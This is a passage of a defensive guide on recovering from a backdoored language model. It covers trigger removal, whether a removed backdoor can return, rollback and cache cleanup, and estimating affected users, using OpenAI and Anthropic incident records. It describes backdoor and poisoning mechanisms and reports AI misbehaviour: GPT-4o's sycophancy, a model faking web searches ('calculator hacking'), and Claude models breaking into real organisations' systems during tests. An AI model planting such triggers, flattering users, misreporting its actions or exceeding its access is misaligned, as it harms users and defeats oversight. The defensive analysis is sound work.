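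After removal, the trigger should no longer affect the model's answers, and the rest of the model's behavior should stay the same. A simple way to do this is to train the model on prompts that contain the trigger, paired with normal answers. *Simulate and Eliminate* calls this overwrite supervised fine-tuning and extends it to triggers that the defender does not know.

Repairing the live version is quick, keeps recent improvements, and gives the company a specific trigger to test afterwards. But an attacker who planted one trigger could have planted another. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to a model's other backdoors when a defender removes only one. They used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and eight backdoors, each triggered by a sequence of three rare words. Depending on the backdoor, the model switched to French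 or German, wrote in capitals or lower case, described something good or bad, or produced one of two fixed sentences.

The team removed one backdoor at a time with 20 training steps, in which 1 percent of the texts contained the trigger followed by their normal continuation. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed capitalisation also suppressed the French one. Removing one of the fixed-sentence backdoors barely affected the French one. The fixed-sentence backdoors stayed near 100 percent when the team removed backdoors of other kinds. Training on clean text for the same number of steps had no effect on any of them.

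Bouger and colleagues also measured how much each removal changed the model's internal activity. Removing one backdoor suppressed another when it changed this activity in nearly the same way as removing the other backdoor directly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the distance between the two sets of changes had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the rate at which the other backdoor still activated. All the triggers were groups of three rare words, though, so the model may partly have learned to ignore such groups.

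The results of Iwahana and colleagues support the same conclusion. Removing one dummy backdoor from a Llama model reduced three hidden ones from 83, 96 and 66 percent to 0, 3 and 0 percent, but all three had the same purpose. So the repair might well remove a second trigger that the company's attacker planted for the same security flaw, but one that leaked conversations could survive. Both teams also note that an attacker could design a backdoor to differ internally from the ones a defender is likely to remove.

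If the company knows which dataset introduced the backdoor, it has a strong reason to train a new version without that dataset instead of repairing the current one. Repair removes the model's response to one trigger and, with luck, some others. A version trained without the poisoned dataset never learns to respond to any of that dataset's triggers, including those nobody found.

### Whether a removed backdoor can come back

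Some repairs suppress a backdoor without removing everything the model learned about it. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, show this for backdoors in adapters. An adapter adds a second term to the output of a layer:

output = Wx + βBAx

Here x is the input to the layer, W holds the fixed weights of the base model, and β is a scaling factor. The matrix A condenses the input into eight numbers, which B turns into a change in the output. The researchers compare this change with and without a phrase added to the end of the prompt and find the direction u that accounts for most of the difference. They replace B with B − uuᵀB so the adapter can no longer push the output in that direction. They do not need the real trigger, because a polite phrase such as "thank you" gives nearly the same direction.

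On a standard test, this reduced the activation rate from 60.4 percent to zero in under five seconds. But when Fu and Gao repaired adapters with published methods of this kind and then trained them for one pass on five poisoned examples, the rate returned to 92 to 100 percent for most of the methods. A clean base model trained on the same examples was still at zero after one pass and reached 100 percent only after the second. The repair had changed B but not A, which still responded to the trigger, so training could quickly restore the missing part. With a stronger method by the same researchers, the rate stayed at zero after the first pass and reached about 43 percent after the second in a test with 50 prompts.

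These models are small, and the five poisoned examples were not mixed with clean data. The result still matters for an assistant that keeps training on user conversations or on updates of the same public dataset. Such an assistant needs a new test for the trigger after every training run, even if the original repair worked perfectly.

The one way to completely remove a backdoor that exists only in an adapter is to delete the adapter. This reduces BA to zero and leaves exactly the base model. The company also loses its customisation and has to repeat the fine-tuning.

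### Filtering inputs and outputs

A filter is the quickest remedy to put in place, and because it leaves the weights unchanged, the model keeps its ordinary abilities except where the filter blocks harmless requests. An input filter refuses requests that contain the trigger or deletes the trigger from them, so its effectiveness depends on how well the company knows the trigger's variants. In the earlier invented case, where fragments of the phrase caused most activations, a filter for the exact phrase would have stopped only 14 percent of them. Such a filter also would not stop a backdoor that responds to length.

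An output filter checks for the bad behaviour itself, so it can also block bad outputs caused by triggers the company has not found. Fu and Gao tested one that examines the structure of generated code rather than its wording, and it caught every malicious example across six ways of disguising the code. The invented company's filter would have to target the distinctive flaw in the complaints, because blocking all insecure code would also block many ordinary answers.

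*CleanGen* (2024) compares the model's word probabilities with those of a second model as the text is generated. A backdoored model gives unusually high probabilities to the words the attacker wants, so the method replaces suspicious words with the second model's. This fails if the second model responds to the same trigger. A company with a poisoned base model would therefore need a second model from a different maker rather than an older version of its own.

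### A rule for choosing the last known-good version

A version's release date is a poor guide to whether it is safe. Zhan and colleagues started from a backdoored model and trained only on clean data, yet the backdoor was still active at the end. Two versions released months apart can therefore carry the same backdoor if they share a base model or an old dataset. To choose between versions, the company needs a record of each one's base model, every dataset used, the template, and any earlier version it was trained from.

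After finding the component through which the backdoor entered, responders should exclude every version that contains it or descends from one that does, then restore the newest remaining version that passes a test with the trigger.

| Where the backdoor entered | Versions to exclude | What to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | None, if the weights are clean | Current weights with a trusted template |
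| Edit of the finished weights | Every copy of the edited file | The final training checkpoint |
| Latest fine-tuning data | The current version | The previous version |
| Older fine-tuning data | Every version trained on it or continued from one that was | The newest version from before that data, or a new one trained without it |
| Base model | Every version built on it | Nothing in the archive; fine-tune a different base model |

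If the test results fit two sources, the company should assume the one lower in the table. For example, an attack such as BadBone can look like poisoned fine-tuning data.

The trigger test also needs more than the 50 prompts that confirmed the backdoor. If the backdoor still activates 1 percent of the time, a version has about a 61 percent chance of passing 50 prompts (0.99^50 ≈ 0.61) and about a 5 percent chance of passing 300. For triggers the company does not know about, its only reason to trust the version is the record of components.

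### The rule applied to a poisoned dataset

Suppose the invented company first used the hub dataset two versions ago. The live version and its predecessor both respond to the trigger. The base model does not, and neither does a fresh copy fine-tuned on trusted data, so the dataset is the likely source.

Restoring the predecessor would therefore not remove the backdoor. The last known-good version is the one before it, which predates the dataset and passes 300 triggered prompts. Users lose the improvements from two updates while the company repeats the fine-tuning without the dataset. The company must start from the base model, because continuing from the predecessor would carry the backdoor into the new version.

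If the company cannot replace the dataset or identify the poisoned examples in it, repeating the fine-tuning would plant the backdoor again unless the training method prevented it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes one such method. The researchers mixed 6,000 examples of insecure code containing a trigger with 6,000 examples of secure code. During training, they added an instruction telling the model to be malicious only when an unusual token appeared. The model then did not learn to misbehave in response to the trigger, even though the instruction did not name the trigger or identify the poisoned examples. Instructions that did not mention a trigger did not work.

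A second method in the SecurityLab report adds extra blocks to the model and directs the malicious behaviour into one of them during training. The developer switches that block off before release. Antipov reports that in tests on four model families, backdoor activation usually fell from 100 percent to between 0 and 10 percent. Iwahana and colleagues can also use their dummy backdoor at this stage. In Llama, it reduced activation of a hidden jailbreak backdoor from 77 to 1 percent. All three methods are a second choice, because leaving out the dataset is simpler and does not depend on what the attacker intended.

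### The rule applied to a poisoned base model

Suppose the base model responds to the trigger but an unrelated model from another maker does not. Every version in the company's archive was built on that base and fails the test, so there is no known-good version to restore. The company has to fine-tune a base model from another maker using the company's own data, which is not under suspicion in this case.

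That takes time, and training the live version on clean data is a poor substitute. If the trigger phrase appears in one request per thousand, the assistant receives it 20,000 times a day. In the 7-billion-parameter model of Zhan and colleagues, the backdoor still activated 20 percent of the time after such training, which would mean 4,000 activations a day here. When the attacker had prepared for the training, the rate was 74 percent, which would mean 14,800 a day.

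In the meantime, the company could serve the other maker's model without customisation, if that model is good enough. Otherwise it could switch off code generation, where the known harm occurs, and filter the rest. Repairing the existing model is easier to defend here than in the dataset case because the alternative is slower. But the company would still be relying on a model in which the maker, or someone with access to the maker's systems, may have planted other triggers.

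### Models and data derived from the compromised version

A rollback changes which model answers users, but it doesn't affect other models the company has already trained on the compromised version's answers. Companies often use a model's answers for distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. They also use the answers to train the model's successor.

The most obvious way for the backdoor to spread to another model is through logs of the exchanges in which it activated. Each one contains the trigger and the bad answer, as an example in an attacker's poisoned dataset would. Suppose the company distilled a small model from a random 1 percent of its 280 million requests, and the trigger activated the backdoor 80 percent of the time. If the trigger appeared once per thousand requests, the sample would contain about 2,240 poisoned examples. If it appeared once per million,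 there would be about two. Souly and colleagues found that the absolute number of poisoned examples matters most, so the small model is much more likely to learn the backdoor in the first case.

There may also be a less visible route. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025) in which a "teacher" model was told to be obsessed with cats and then continued sequences of numbers. Although the numbers did not mention cats, a "student" model fine-tuned on them sometimes named cats as its favourite animal. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Cloud and colleagues also found it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and another team found it in a small Gemma model.

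Which derived models to suspect depends on the conditions under which the effect occurs. Cloud and colleagues did not see it when teacher and student came from different base models. The title of the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA. If that is right, a student trained by changing all its weights would be at less risk. The method behind OpenAI's fine-tuning service is not public, so it is hard to say whether the strongest results fit this explanation.

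In these experiments, the teacher had its obsession the whole time it was writing, whereas a backdoored model behaves normally in nearly all of its answers. The experiments therefore don't establish that a dormant backdoor can spread through answers to prompts that lack the trigger. A model that shares the compromised version's base and was trained on its answers is still a sensible one to test first.

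The company can test each derived model with the known trigger and its variants. It should also not train future models on any text that the compromised version generated, because removing only the examples that contain the known trigger would miss outputs caused by a second trigger, if there is one. The company should not delete the logs, because it still needs them to estimate how many users were affected.

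## Provider incident records: how a model serving millions is rolled back

After choosing a version to restore, the invented company still has to deploy it to 2 million daily users. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a detailed account of a similar reversal in 2025. Both were reversing quality faults they had introduced themselves, with no attacker involved. Their accounts are good evidence of how long a reversal takes and where a faulty version remains, but they cannot show how an attacker would react. The closest guidance on attackers comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and covers cybersecurity incidents in general.

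### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. An update in April 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline for a GPT-4o update that made the model more sycophantic. The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. It monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy quickly. On Monday 28 April it started a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

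OpenAI restored the older version to free users first. On Tuesday its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was still working on paid subscriptions, as MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reported. All users had the older version by late that day, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). The exposure therefore lasted about five days, roughly two of them after OpenAI had recognised the fault.

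The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests before launch, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. It initially attributed the sycophancy to several changes that had combined badly. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

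A backdoor would pass such tests too and would take longer to notice. Sycophancy appeared in everyday conversations, so complaints arrived within days, but a backdoor with a rare trigger might produce only a handful of complaints.

### Anthropic's three faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic serves its Claude models on its own platform and through partner clouds Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, using three types of chip. In early August 2025 some users complained of worse answers, but the company could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three separate faults in the serving systems.

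| Fault | Introduced | Models | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers meant for very long inputs | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix deployed on 4 September; complete on Anthropic's platform and Vertex AI by 16 September, on Bedrock by 18 September |
| A wrong setting produced stray characters and errors in code | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| A compiler bug sometimes dropped the most likely next token | 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both) | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, Opus 3 on 12 September, Sonnet 4 as a precaution |

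The routing fault initially affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the fault much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 percent of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. This is higher than the share of requests because each person sends many messages. The fault peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Vertex AI.

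The compiler bug was the hardest to pin down. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether the engineers had debugging tools on. In December 2024 they had added a workaround for a related problem, which also happened to hide this bug. They removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the cause. They could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway.

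Anthropic also declared the problem solved too early. On 9 September 2025, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted a notice that described a fault in Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 as resolved. Three days later, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), and closed the incident on 17 September.

Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. They restrict when engineers can read conversations, especially ones users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not see the exchanges they needed. A backdoor investigation would face the same problem, because the trigger may appear only in conversations that nobody reported.

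### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes another set of faults in spring 2026. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, and on 7 April it reversed the change after complaints. On 16 April it added a system-prompt instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but broader tests then found a 3 percent drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

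The remaining fault is the most relevant to a rollback. From 26 March, Claude Code was supposed to discard old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it do so again at every later turn of the session, which made the model forgetful. Two unrelated internal experiments hid the bug from Anthropic's engineers, who took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April and later promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version.

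### Preserving the evidence

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), also known as SP 800-61 Revision 3, is NIST's current advice. It leaves out technical instructions because these change too quickly and differ too much between organisations. Guidance specific to AI is less developed. NIST plans to update its incident-response practices for attacks on AI, and *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues) is a preliminary draft. *AI Incident Response* (2026), by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, includes response playbooks and a part on model incidents. For now, an operator has to combine NIST's general advice with the providers' experience.

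The company should copy the evidence before it changes anything, because a rollback may overwrite the servers that hold it. It needs:

- the weights, any adapters and the chat template, copied from the live servers as well as the archive, since someone may have edited the deployed files
- a hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file
- the configuration, including system prompts, routing rules, software versions and the type of chip
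- the logs of conversations and tool use, and the records of who opened or changed the stored weights

A model's configuration can help identify the cause of an incident. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company investigated why its models increasingly mentioned goblins. An optional "Nerdy" personality, set by its own system prompt, accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent per answer with that prompt as without it. An operator that logged conversations without their system prompts could not make this comparison.

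Nelson and colleagues recommend recording every step of the investigation, protecting the records from alteration and limiting who can read them. They also advise weighing the cost of keeping evidence against the chance of a prosecution. Text logs cost little to store, since the 280 million requests would fill only about 1.1 terabytes if each takes up 4 kilobytes. Automatic deletion is a greater danger than the storage cost, so the company should suspend it immediately.

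A program can search these logs for a suspected trigger and return only a count, so staff don't have to read every conversation. A few authorised people can then look at the matches. The company can copy all this material while another team applies a stopgap.

### Applying a stopgap

OpenAI's change to the system prompt gave users some relief before the rollback began. A prompt change is a weaker remedy for a backdoor, because the model may ignore the instruction when the trigger is present. Prompt changes can also do damage, as Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short did.

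Users can also remove a stopgap that is stored on their own machines. OpenAI told a later model not to mention goblins in Codex, its programming tool, and then published a command that lets users launch Codex without that instruction. This did no harm, but an intruder on a user's machine could remove a safeguard in the same way.

Disabling tools on the company's servers avoids both problems. If the surrounding software blocks emails and commands, the backdoor cannot make the assistant send or run them, whatever the model writes. The invented company can similarly switch off code generation as a stopgap, while people who want recipes continue as before.

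A filter on inputs or outputs would be less disruptive, but it can also flag harmless requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic accepted more flags on harmless programming requests when it brought the model back in July 2026 with an additional filter. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how long each measure will last, for example hours for an emergency workaround and two weeks for a temporary one.

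### Moving traffic in stages

As Nelson and colleagues recommend, the company should check the old files for signs of compromise before restoring anything, and check the restored system again before users reach it. The company can then give the older version a small share of the traffic, say 5 percent for half an hour, and increase the share if nothing breaks. An older model may need more chips than the company has free, or may not work with software written for its successor.

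A slow rollback does more harm when the model has a backdoor than when it has a quality fault that annoys users. If the invented company moved its traffic evenly over 24 hours, as OpenAI's timetable might suggest, the compromised version would still serve about 10 million of that day's 20 million requests. Suppose the trigger appears in one request per thousand and activates the backdoor 80 percent of the time. The backdoor would then activate 8,000 more times, compared with about 1,300 if the company took four hours. With code generation already switched off, few or none of these activations would produce flawed code.

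The company should move programming requests in the first stage and general conversation in the last, because the backdoor does harm in programming.

### Sessions, caches and copies that the switch can miss

Changing the default model does not remove everything the compromised version left behind, including in conversations already under way. Anthropic's routing in 2025 was "sticky", so once a request had gone to a wrong server, the user's next messages tended to go there too. The provider should therefore close open sessions or force them onto the restored version. The restored version still processes the earlier conversation at each turn, so it may build on flawed code that the compromised version wrote. Starting a new conversation and checking the old code separately is safer.

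The company should also set aside any memories that the compromised version wrote for use in later conversations. OpenAI saw cases in which memories carried between conversations made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Caches can also outlast a rollback. A response cache stores finished answers to repeated questions, so it could keep serving flawed code after the compromised weights have been removed. A prompt cache stores a model's intermediate calculations for text it has already processed. The company should empty both, because their contents came from the compromised version.

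Developers who use the model through the company's API often pin a particular version so that its behaviour does not change without warning. A new default does not affect them, so the company has to withdraw the pinned version and either return an error or redirect requests to the restored version. An error is easy to notice but may break the developer's product, while a redirect keeps the product running on a model the developer has not tested.

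Some customers may have fine-tuned the compromised version, and the rule for choosing a known-good version excludes those models too. The company needs to repeat the fine-tuning from a clean version with the customers' data. Attaching a customer's adapter to older weights might not work, because the customer trained it to adjust different weights.

Changes to a model can reach partner clouds on a different timetable from the provider's own services. Anthropic's routing fix reached Bedrock 14 days after the company first deployed it. Fable 5 was due back on Anthropic's own services on 1 July 2026, but the company promised its return to partner clouds only "as quickly as possible". The invented company should record separately when exposure ended on each platform it sells through.

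Copies on users' devices take even longer to replace. Anthropic released its fix for the forgetful sessions as a new version of Claude Code, and a fix like this helps only people who install it. If an app contains the model itself, a phone that stays offline for a month can keep running the backdoored copy all that time. The company can refuse connections from the old app, but this doesn't stop a model that runs offline.

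### Testing the live service with the trigger

The company tested the restored version before moving traffic to it, but it also needs to send the trigger to the live service, in case some servers are still running the backdoored one. Suppose 0.8 percent of requests still reach such a server, the same share that Anthropic's routing fault affected at first, and the trigger works 80 percent of the time. Each test request then has a 0.64 percent chance of exposing the problem. After 300 requests, the chance that none of them has exposed it is about 15 percent (0.9936^300 ≈ 0.15). The company needs about 470 requests to cut this to 5 percent.

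This calculation assumes that each request has an independent chance of reaching any server. With sticky routing, hundreds of messages in one conversation may test only one machine, so the company should open a new session for each request. It should repeat the test on every platform and type of chip, with tools disabled so that triggering the backdoor does no damage.

Finding very rare leftovers of the old model takes too many test requests. At a rate of 0.0004 percent, the upper limit Anthropic gave for Vertex AI, the company would need about 940,000. It is easier to have every server report the hash of the files it has loaded, although a server with the right files may still return an answer from an old cache.

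The company should also test its other models. Anthropic added Opus 3 to its list of affected models only after it called the incident resolved, and Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search beyond the known targets can let an incident continue elsewhere. Anthropic also decided to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. Continuous testing could also catch a compromised server that comes back into use a week later.

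### Preventing the compromised version from returning

A withdrawn model can return to service by accident. Servers that start automatically when demand rises load whatever version their settings specify, and an emergency backup may still contain the old files. The company should have its serving software refuse any file whose hash matches a withdrawn one. It should also move the preserved evidence to storage that the deployment system cannot read. Compressing a model or saving it in another format changes the hash, so the company also needs to block any version recorded as derived from a withdrawn model.

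An operator that finds a backdoor should also pause any training run that started from the compromised version or uses its answers. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found out why its models kept mentioning goblins, and the new model's training data contained many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". By then the habit had spread beyond the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.5 had it too, although OpenAI never offered that personality with the new model.

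The trigger test should become a permanent part of every release, because a later team could remove a backdoor filter in good faith, as Anthropic's engineers did with the December workaround.

An intruder who can still change the stored weights could undo all of these steps, so the company must close that access before it puts a clean version in the same storage. Nelson and colleagues add that an organisation may have to replace its hardware after a highly sophisticated attack whose full methods remain unknown.

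### When the model acts as an agent

An agent may have made changes that a rollback won't undo. It may also hold credentials, such as passwords and access keys, and an attacker who has copied them can keep using them after the model is removed. In experiments by Zhan and colleagues, the backdoor uploaded a file of such credentials. The company should revoke the agent's credentials as part of the stopgap and replace any other secrets the agent could read.

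It should also look for ways an intruder could get back in. NIST's advice on removing an intruder includes disabling breached accounts and deleting whatever the intruder left behind to keep access. An agent could have left a new user account, a scheduled task or an extra key on a server.

The company then has to review what the agent produced. Suppose 1 percent of the 280 million requests led to an action, such as changing a file or sending a message. That would leave 2.8 million action records, too many to read. If the company knows the trigger and it appears in one request per thousand, searching for it would narrow these to about 2,800. If the company does not know the trigger, it can begin with the actions that could do the most damage, including code added to shared projects, changes to access rights and messages sent outside the organisation.

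Files need particular care because other agents may read them later. The restored version could follow harmful instructions in a note left in a project folder, even though its own weights are clean.

### What the older version costs

A rollback removes good changes along with bad ones. OpenAI's April update included work on memory and fresher data, and users lost those improvements when OpenAI rolled it back to remove the sycophancy. An older model may also lack protection against jailbreaks that researchers have reported since its release.

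Old weights can behave unexpectedly in a newer product. Anthropic adjusts Claude Code before each model release because every model behaves a little differently. If the invented company restored its old weights under the current system prompt, it would serve an untested combination. It should also restore the matching prompt and template, if they are clean.

The drawbacks of rolling back rarely justify continuing to serve a version with a confirmed backdoor, especially when the company can switch off the affected feature instead. The company can limit those drawbacks by choosing the newest clean version and replacing it soon.

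### Rolling back immediately or watching first

The company also has to decide when to act. Nelson and colleagues at NIST describe a trade-off between recovering quickly and taking time to observe the attacker or investigate more thoroughly. Some organisations redirect an attacker to a sandbox, an isolated environment where staff can watch the attacker. The NIST team advises consulting the legal department first, and warns that the delay can be dangerous because the attacker may break into other systems.

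An immediate rollback protects people who do not know they are at risk. The invented assistant receives about 830,000 requests an hour. If one request in a thousand contains the trigger and the backdoor activates 80 percent of the time, each hour of delay adds about 670 activations. Much of the evidence will survive the rollback if the company has copied the weights and logs. The company also does not need to be certain before it acts, as Anthropic showed when it reversed the change on Sonnet 4. It can undo an unnecessary rollback, but not a break-in at a customer's website.

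Watching the attacker before rolling back makes most sense when the company does not know the trigger or how the attacker got in. An attacker who sends the trigger personally may reveal an account and a purpose, but only while the backdoor still works. A sudden rollback would warn the attacker, who might then delete their traces, turn to a partner cloud that still has the compromised version, or use a second backdoor. If the previous version contains the same backdoor, rolling back to it would warn the attacker without protecting any users.

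If the company leaves the model running to watch the backdoor, the number of activations depends on how common the trigger is. Six hours would allow about 4,000 activations if the trigger appears in one request per thousand, and about four if it appears in one per million. A company that has not found the trigger has the most to learn from watching, but it also has the most difficulty judging whether to do so, because it does not know which figure applies. Watching also reveals little if the trigger is a date, a topic or the length of the input, because ordinary users then set it off unintentionally and the saved logs will show the same requests.

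A company can switch off the harmful feature, move users to a clean version and keep the compromised model running in an isolated sandbox, with no tools and no way to answer users. If its privacy rules allow, the company can send copies of real requests to the sandboxed model and look for those where its answers differ sharply from the clean model's. An attacker who tries the trigger will still notice that it has stopped working, unless the company routes that account to the sandbox.

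The hypothetical company already knows what harm the backdoor in its model does and can block it by disabling code generation. Once it has done that, a few hours of observation with a fixed deadline would be defensible. Waiting while code generation is still enabled means knowingly giving customers flawed code.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

A hosted model is comparatively easy to withdraw because customers do not have copies of it. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic had to disable Fable 5 and a related model for all customers to comply with a US government order, while its other models stayed available, according to a company statement quoted in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026).

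An organisation that has published a model's weights cannot roll back the model this way, because every download is a complete copy that runs without connecting to the organisation's servers. Deleting the original page stops new downloads from that page but does not affect existing copies, including those that other people have compressed, renamed, fine-tuned or uploaded elsewhere.

The maker can label the old page, release a clean replacement and publish the hash of the compromised file so that people can check their own copies. But someone with a converted copy will get a different hash and may wrongly conclude that the copy is safe. Download counts also don't show how many people are at risk, since one person may serve a downloaded model to thousands of others.

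## Statistical estimates: how many users were affected

After restoring a clean version, the invented company still has to work out which users the backdoor affected. It has to examine 280 million requests, which 5 million people sent over 14 days. How accurately it can count the affected users depends mostly on whether it knows the trigger and which logs still exist.

### Why daily users times days gives the wrong number

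To estimate how many users were affected, the company should count distinct accounts across the whole 14-day window. Multiplying 2 million daily users by 14 days is quicker, but the result of 28 million is a count of user-days, which counts someone 14 times if they opened the assistant every day. Users opened the assistant on an average of 5.6 days, so 28 million is 5.6 times too high. The count of distinct accounts is also approximate, because a family may share one account and one person may have two.

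The result is only the number of exposed users. To estimate how many of them were affected, the company needs to know how often the backdoor activated and how the activations were spread across users.

### The chance of meeting a fault at least once

Suppose a fault hits each request with probability p, independently of every other request. One request escapes with probability 1 − p, and n requests all escape with probability (1 − p)^n. A person who sends n requests therefore meets the fault at least once with probability

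1 − (1 − p)^n

When p × n is small, this probability is very close to p × n. Adding it up over all users, using each user's own n, gives the expected number of users affected.

Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 allows a rough check, because Anthropic published the shares of both requests and users that were affected. The fault initially affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. Someone who sent 44 independent requests therefore had about a 30 percent chance of encountering it at least once (1 − 0.992^44 ≈ 0.30), which matches the share of Claude Code users that Anthropic reported. The match is weak evidence for the formula, because Anthropic did not say how many requests those users sent. A programming tool can easily send more than 44 requests in a day, and the formula gives 98 percent for someone who sent 500.

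Sticky routing is one reason the formula can be wrong. If the service picks a server once per conversation, 44 requests in four conversations give a user only four independent chances of encountering the fault, so the probability falls from 30 percent to about 3 percent. The few users who do encounter the fault encounter it repeatedly.

The rate also changed over time, so a single average would hide how much a user's risk depended on when they sent requests. In the worst hour, 16 percent of requests went to the wrong servers, so a user who sent two independent requests in that hour had a 29 percent chance of having at least one misrouted. For a user who sent 20 requests at the ordinary rate of 0.8 percent and one in the worst hour, the chance was 1 − 0.992^20 × 0.84, or about 28 percent.

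Using the average number of requests per person causes a similar error. If everyone sent exactly 56 requests, a fault affecting 0.8 percent of requests would reach 36 percent of people. If half sent 6 and the other half 106, the average would still be 56, but the fault would reach only 31 percent of people because it would affect many of the heavy users more than once.

### From activations to people

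Suppose the trigger in the invented example appears in one request per 100,000. The window then contains 2,800 triggered requests. At an activation rate of 80 percent, the backdoor activates in 2,240 of them.

If triggers are spread independently across users, hardly anyone sends more than one, so about 2,800 people sent a triggered request and about 2,240 of them were affected. But if the trigger is a phrase from the documentation of an obscure programming library, and each person who uses that library sends it 20 times, then only 140 people sent it. Practically all of them were affected, since the chance of being unaffected all 20 times is 0.2^20.

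In general, if each person met the trigger k times and the activation rate is a, then

affected users = (triggered requests / k) × (1 − (1 − a)^k)

With two triggers per person, for example, 1,400 people met the trigger and 1,344 were affected. Each affected user had at least one activation, so 2,240 activations means at most 2,240 affected users, however the triggers were spread. The lower limit could be close to zero, because the attacker may have sent most of the triggered requests from a few accounts while testing the backdoor.

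The company can count affected users directly by searching logs that link each request to an account. It should use the formulas only for the traffic it cannot search.

### When the company knows the trigger

The company searches all of the model's inputs for the trigger and for the variants that activated the backdoor in its tests. It can also look for near matches, such as strings that differ from the trigger by one or two characters, and test any that appear often. For each match, a program records the account, the time and whether the answer contains the flaw.

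Where the log kept the request but not the answer, the company can replay the request on the preserved model in its isolated environment. Ten replays that produce the flaw eight times suggest an activation rate of 80 percent for that request. A user with several matched requests was affected with probability

1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(1 − a₃)…

where each a is the activation rate of one request. Someone with two requests at 80 percent and one at 5 percent has about a 96 percent chance of having been affected. The company can add these probabilities across users to estimate the total, even though it can't say for certain which individuals were affected.

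Replay at this scale is practical. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models. To predict how often a new model would misbehave, the researchers kept each conversation up to a user's message and had the new model write the next answer. Another model then graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Predicted and actual rates differed by a factor of 1.75 on average.

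The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much worse. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator and acts as if it had searched the web. The real rate was 35.2. Most of the team's largest errors came from differences between the replay environment and the live service. Williams and colleagues suspect their replay software, which generated answers differently from the live service, and say they have since fixed this. With an error of the same size, the invented company would estimate about 108 activations instead of 2,240. The company should therefore replay requests with the original template, system prompt, settings and type of chip, and check the method on requests whose original answers it still has.

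Agents are harder to replay because their behaviour depends on files and websites that may have changed. Rerunning a compromised agent on live systems could also repeat the harm. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When the imitating model had no extra help, another model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. When it could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5 percent, which is close to chance.

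### Checking what a log search missed

A search can also fail because it leaves out some of the logs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search for security tests in which Claude models had unexpectedly reached the internet. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. Within a day of starting, it had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems.

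The review had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, starting with an automated scan for signs of internet access such as public network addresses. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the wider search found no further cases.

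Anthropic could read these test logs freely, but customer conversations would be harder to search. The company can guard against the same mistake by comparing the number of requests in the logs it searched with the number its servers handled. If the servers handled 280 million requests and the search covered 262 million, the search missed 18 million.

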